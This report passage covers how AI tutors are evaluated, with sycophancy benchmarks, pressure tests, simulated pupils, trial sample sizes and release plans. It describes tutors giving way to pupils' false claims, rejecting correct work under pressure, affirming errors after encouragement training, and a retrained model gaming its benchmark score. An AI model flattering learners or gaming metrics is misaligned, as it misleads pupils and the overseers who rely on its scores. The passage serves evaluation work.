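When a tutor agrees with a pupil's mistaken guess, the guess appears to the pupil to have been checked. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a user at the expense of the truth. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, argue that developers should test for sycophancy before putting a tutor in classrooms.

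They collected 360 misconceptions from six subjects and wrote short dialogues in which a student states one, the tutor replies and the student objects. The objection takes one of three forms: advanced jargon that does not fit the lesson, an appeal to authority such as "my notes say I'm right", or a plea not to be told they are wrong. Only the tutor's second reply counts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave way about 14% of the time, but to different kinds of pressure:

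| Model | Jargon | Authority | Plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 15.3% | 8.9% |

The same two models also served as judges, and they disagreed about what counts as giving way. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies, while Claude flagged 14% of them. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the 530 disagreements and decided that the tutor had given way in 520. They also checked 98 replies that neither judge had flagged, and decided that the tutor had given way in 10. If the judges missed the same share of all unflagged replies, the true rate of giving way would be about 23%. An independent panel might judge some replies differently, since a kind correction can look much like giving way politely.

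The reverse mistake is to tell a pupil that correct work is wrong. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in October 2026 on engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up roofs and bridges. Every model found at least 90% of the errors that the researchers had planted in students' work. But the models differed widely when a student insisted that a correct solution was wrong, saying that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it. On problems they had solved themselves, the best model rejected the correct work 1.6% of the time and the worst 50%. The researchers did not ask the same question without this pressure, so some of those rejections may have had nothing to do with it.

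This problem is therefore nearly solved in the leading models, but not in others that a school might buy. Training a tutor to be encouraging can make the problem worse. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) found that tutors trained this way affirmed students' false statements unusually often. One repeated a student's claim that ice freezes at 32°C.

A developer who tests only a tutor's first replies will miss most of its sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in general conversation and found that 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. A system prompt that emphasised facts made every model less sycophantic, but it also made them withhold support from people who deserved it. A tutor with such a prompt might reliably correct a pupil's mistakes with fractions but leave the pupil feeling stupid.

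### From the reply to the learner

All these tests examine what the tutor writes, and a better reply does not always lead to better learning. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) recommends asking separately whether a change to a tutor alters the help students get and whether that help improves learning. Apostolakis and colleagues cite a randomised trial, apparently the Turkish one described in the first section, in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better on practice problems but then scored 17% lower in an exam without it. A version designed to tutor largely avoided that harm.

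Asking teachers to rate an AI tutor's replies helps, but neither their ratings nor students' own show what a student learned. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) studied AI comments on more than 20,000 essay drafts by learners of English. Teachers mostly approved of the comments, and students gave more likes than dislikes, but students did not reliably like the comments that teachers rated highly.

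Training a tutor to score well on a benchmark can make it worse. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) devised a score for how well a sequence of activities suits a particular learner. They retrained a model on the cases where a tutor had scored worst, and the average score for those cases rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But thirty-one trained educators, who did not know which version they were reading, gave the retrained version an average rating of 3.03, down from 4.46 before retraining. The retrained model had repeated the single best-scoring choice in every activity. Training a tutor against a checklist of unintended lessons could likewise produce one that gives the same bland, safe sentence in every situation.

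### Four ways to ask a learner

To test what pupils took away from a lesson, researchers randomly assign each pupil one of two versions, then ask questions that reveal what the pupils concluded. Whoever scores the answers should not know which version a pupil read.

| Method | Example | Answer that would worry the team |
|---|---|---|
| Teach-back | "What would you tell a friend who missed this lesson on exam nerves?" | "If you feel sick before a test, you have anxiety." |
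| Transfer question | "Your uncle shows you a game and says not to tell your mum. What would you do?" | "Nothing, because he isn't a stranger." |
| What most people do | "Out of 100 people your age, how many do you think vape?" | A higher average than in the other group |
| Delayed follow-up | The same questions a few weeks later | "I think it said Haitians ate pets." |

In teach-back, the pupil explains the lesson in their own words. Doctors and nurses use it to check whether patients have understood medical instructions. It can reveal a conclusion that no adult thought to ask about, so it should come before more specific questions. However, a pupil with a good memory may repeat the tutor's sentences, so the most useful parts of an answer are those that the lesson did not contain.

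Transfer questions ask about cases the lesson did not cover, which makes it harder for learners to answer by repeating what they were told. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, distinguishes transfer from performance during the lesson, learning, and what students remember later. As the experiment with the cartoon about honesty showed, children can understand a lesson without applying it to a new case. Half of the new cases should fall outside the rule, to identify pupils who have learned to distrust everyone, such as one who would report both the uncle and a cousin planning a surprise party.

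Asking pupils what most people do measures a descriptive norm, which the pretests for the American anti-drug campaign left out. A question about how many people vape could itself suggest that vaping is common, just as a warning can. A team can reduce this risk by mixing the question with others about ordinary habits, such as playing an instrument or walking to school. The team should ask for a number instead of offering choices, because a scale running from 20% to 80% would show pupils which answers the team considers plausible.

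Both harms and benefits may appear only some time after a lesson. A quiz at the end of the lesson would have missed the benefit in the decimal trials and the possible harm in the English mental health trial. Answering questions straight after the lesson may also change what pupils remember, so a careful team would save some questions for the follow-up.

### How well simulated pupils match real ones

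Simulated pupils are tempting because real ones are slow and expensive to recruit. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated pupils with real ones, using online chats between mathematics tutors and middle school pupils. At each point in a chat, a model wrote the pupil's next message. When the real pupil made an error, models that had only been told to act like a student made the same error 1% to 3% of the time. Smaller models trained on real chats did so 5% to 8% of the time.

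Predicting one child's exact mistake is very hard, and nobody knows how well a perfect simulation would do. But the simulated pupils also differed from real ones in simpler ways. They got too many answers right, and their replies were too long and too neat. When asked if it was ready to enter an answer, one simulated pupil replied in a full sentence with a dash and a full stop, whereas the real pupil had typed "yes".

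*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, November 2026) found that simulated primary pupils most often broke their assigned profiles by showing knowledge or using methods they were not supposed to have. Each profile described what the pupil understood and which mistakes it should make. In 130 conversations with teachers, each containing at least one lapse, this kind made up 37% to 67% of lapses, depending on the task.

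Conversation made these lapses more common. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a subtraction question that had caused one before. The model broke its profile 62% of the time when the question came alone, and 70% to 90% of the time when it came with the earlier conversation. More capable models generally did better, but asking a model to reason for longer did not reliably help.

A simulated pupil may also learn from an explanation that should not have helped. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, describe a pupil who works out 182 − 125 as 63, by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. An explanation of borrowing should help this pupil. A remark about some other mistake, or just "That's wrong, try again", probably should not. They measured the difference with a selective flip score:

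*S* = *F*ₜ − ½(*F*ₘ + *F*₉)

*F*ₜ is how often the simulated pupil switches to the right answer after feedback on its actual misconception. *F*ₘ is the same rate after feedback on a different misconception, and *F*₉ is the rate after the pupil is told only that the answer is wrong. A pupil who always switches after feedback on its actual misconception, and never after the other two kinds, would score 1. One who switches equally often after all three would score 0. In one set of arithmetic problems, the largest of the seven models had rates of 96%, 94% and 93%, for a score of about 0.02.

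The test was somewhat unfair because it gave the models the pupil's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. But when Xu and colleagues specified the misconceptions, their simulated pupils still dropped them. Training helped a good deal. After Do and colleagues trained one small model on examples of pupils holding on to a misconception, its score rose by more than 0.5.

Both studies used mathematics or science. Simulated learners may be no better at predicting reactions to a lesson about vaping or girls and mathematics, where learners may draw wrong conclusions about people. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) found that six models had only a limited ability to predict how real learners rated feedback on biology questions. According to *StudentSim* (2026), which trains simulators on the records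 of individual learners, teachers also find simulated students too attentive. A real ten-year-old may skip sentences that a simulated student would take in, including the one that makes a lesson safe.

A simulated pupil is more useful for finding faults in a lesson than for ruling them out. If it gets the question about the friend's code wrong, the developer can find the gap in the scam lesson and fix it in minutes. But a correct answer may come from the underlying model's earlier training rather than from the lesson.

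### How many pupils a trial needs

The English AWARE trial found an increase of 0.09 standard deviations in emotional difficulties after one mental health course. A team that wants to know if its tutor has a similar effect needs far more pupils than a normal product test. The number in each group is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

In the formula, *d* is the effect size, here 0.09. The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, which a tutor with no effect would cross by luck in 5% of trials. The 0.84 comes from the trial's power, which is its chance of finding an effect of that size if it exists. Researchers often choose 80%, which means they would miss such an effect one time in five. The formula gives about 1,940 pupils per group. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect would quadruple the number of pupils needed.

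That assumes the team randomizes pupils individually. If it randomizes whole classes, it has to multiply the number of pupils by the correction from the first section, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the class size and *r*, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variation between classes. With classes of 25 and an *r* of 0.03, the multiplier is 1.72, so each group needs about 3,330 pupils, or 134 classes.

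| What the trial has to detect | Pupils per group |
|---|---|
| An effect of 0.09, pupils assigned separately | 1,940 |
| An effect of 0.09, classes of 25, *r* = 0.03 | 3,330 |
| An effect of 0.09, classes of 25, *r* = 0.1 | 6,590 |
| A false belief in 30% of pupils instead of 20%, assigned separately | 290 |
| A false belief in 71% of pupils instead of 52%, assigned separately | 100 |

A pilot with 50 pupils in each group would have only about a 7% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. Even if it found no difference, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.39 to 0.39, so the tutor could still be doing four times as much harm as the course in AWARE may have done. To rule out a harm of a given size, a team needs an interval that excludes it. With 1,940 pupils per group, a trial of a harmless tutor has an 80% chance of excluding a harm of 0.09.

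Small studies can still find large effects on beliefs. The last row of the table uses the results for adults who read "girls do as well as boys" or "girls and boys do equally well". A wording problem of that size would show up with 100 pupils per group. Even 20 interviews are worthwhile. If one pupil in five misreads a lesson, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of the 20 will misread it. But if none of them does, as many as 14% of all pupils still might.

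### A plan for a product team

Before release, a team can use benchmarks and simulated pupils to find bad replies, then interview about 20 real pupils on each risky subject and rewrite what those pupils misunderstand. Next, it can run a randomised comparison of the lessons that most pupils will see. The team should keep some test questions out of training and tuning, so that a good score does not just reflect practice on the test.

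For each reply on a risky subject, the team should log the text, the pupil's age band, the versions of the model and system prompt, and the result of any automatic check. A trial's findings may not hold for a new model, so the team needs to know which version was tested. The team should also mark conversations in which the tutor changed its answer after a pupil objected, and have people read a sample of them. If a trial later shows that a standard reply misled pupils, the team can use the log to count how many received it.

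The team should look first at how results differ by age, since a lesson that works at 14 may fail at 8. It should also look separately at pupils who are still learning the language, those with special educational needs, those who already have symptoms when the subject is mental health, and members of any group that the lesson describes. It should choose a few of these groups before seeing the results, because among 20 comparisons one will probably look significant by chance. If a group makes up a tenth of pupils, detecting an effect of 0.09 within it would take about 19,400 pupils per version. Recruiting extra pupils from that group is cheaper, and interviews are better than nothing.

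A single reply that gives a pupil a method of self-harm, or sends a child back to the person hurting them, should stop a release without waiting for a trial to confirm it. For false beliefs, the team can set a limit in advance, such as 5 more misled pupils per 100 than with the old lesson. The new lesson passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies below that limit. If the old lesson misleads 20% of pupils and the new one is equally good, about 1,000 pupils per group would give it an 80% chance of passing. If the interval crosses the limit, the team doesn't yet know whether the new lesson is acceptable, and it should keep the old lesson or leave the subject to a teacher while it collects more answers. This is stricter than releasing the lesson unless a trial proves harm, because a small trial can miss real harm.

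Some teams already act on test results. KORA reports that a company called Pebble changed its model provider after running the benchmark, then revised its system prompt and ran the test again.

American privacy law generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13, and European law puts extra limits on data about health or ethnic origin. A team often needs such data to see who is being harmed. The researchers who studied feedback on English essays, for example, were not allowed to use individual students' gender in their analysis. A team can ask for these details only from families who agree to take part in a study, store them separately from the chats, and delete them when the study ends.

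The team should get consent before randomly assigning lessons, to avoid uneven groups like those in the Australian trial of infant simulators. A delayed follow-up also requires a way to match each pupil's answers over time. Using random codes keeps pupils' names private, but someone must still be able to identify a pupil who writes in a teach-back answer that they want to die. The team should tell families about that exception at the start.

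Researchers can ask most questions about what pupils took away without requiring them to reveal anything private. For example, they can describe an invented girl who feels sick before every football match but is fine once it starts, and ask what she should do. Pupils can then show how they understood a lesson about nerves without saying how they feel before an exam.
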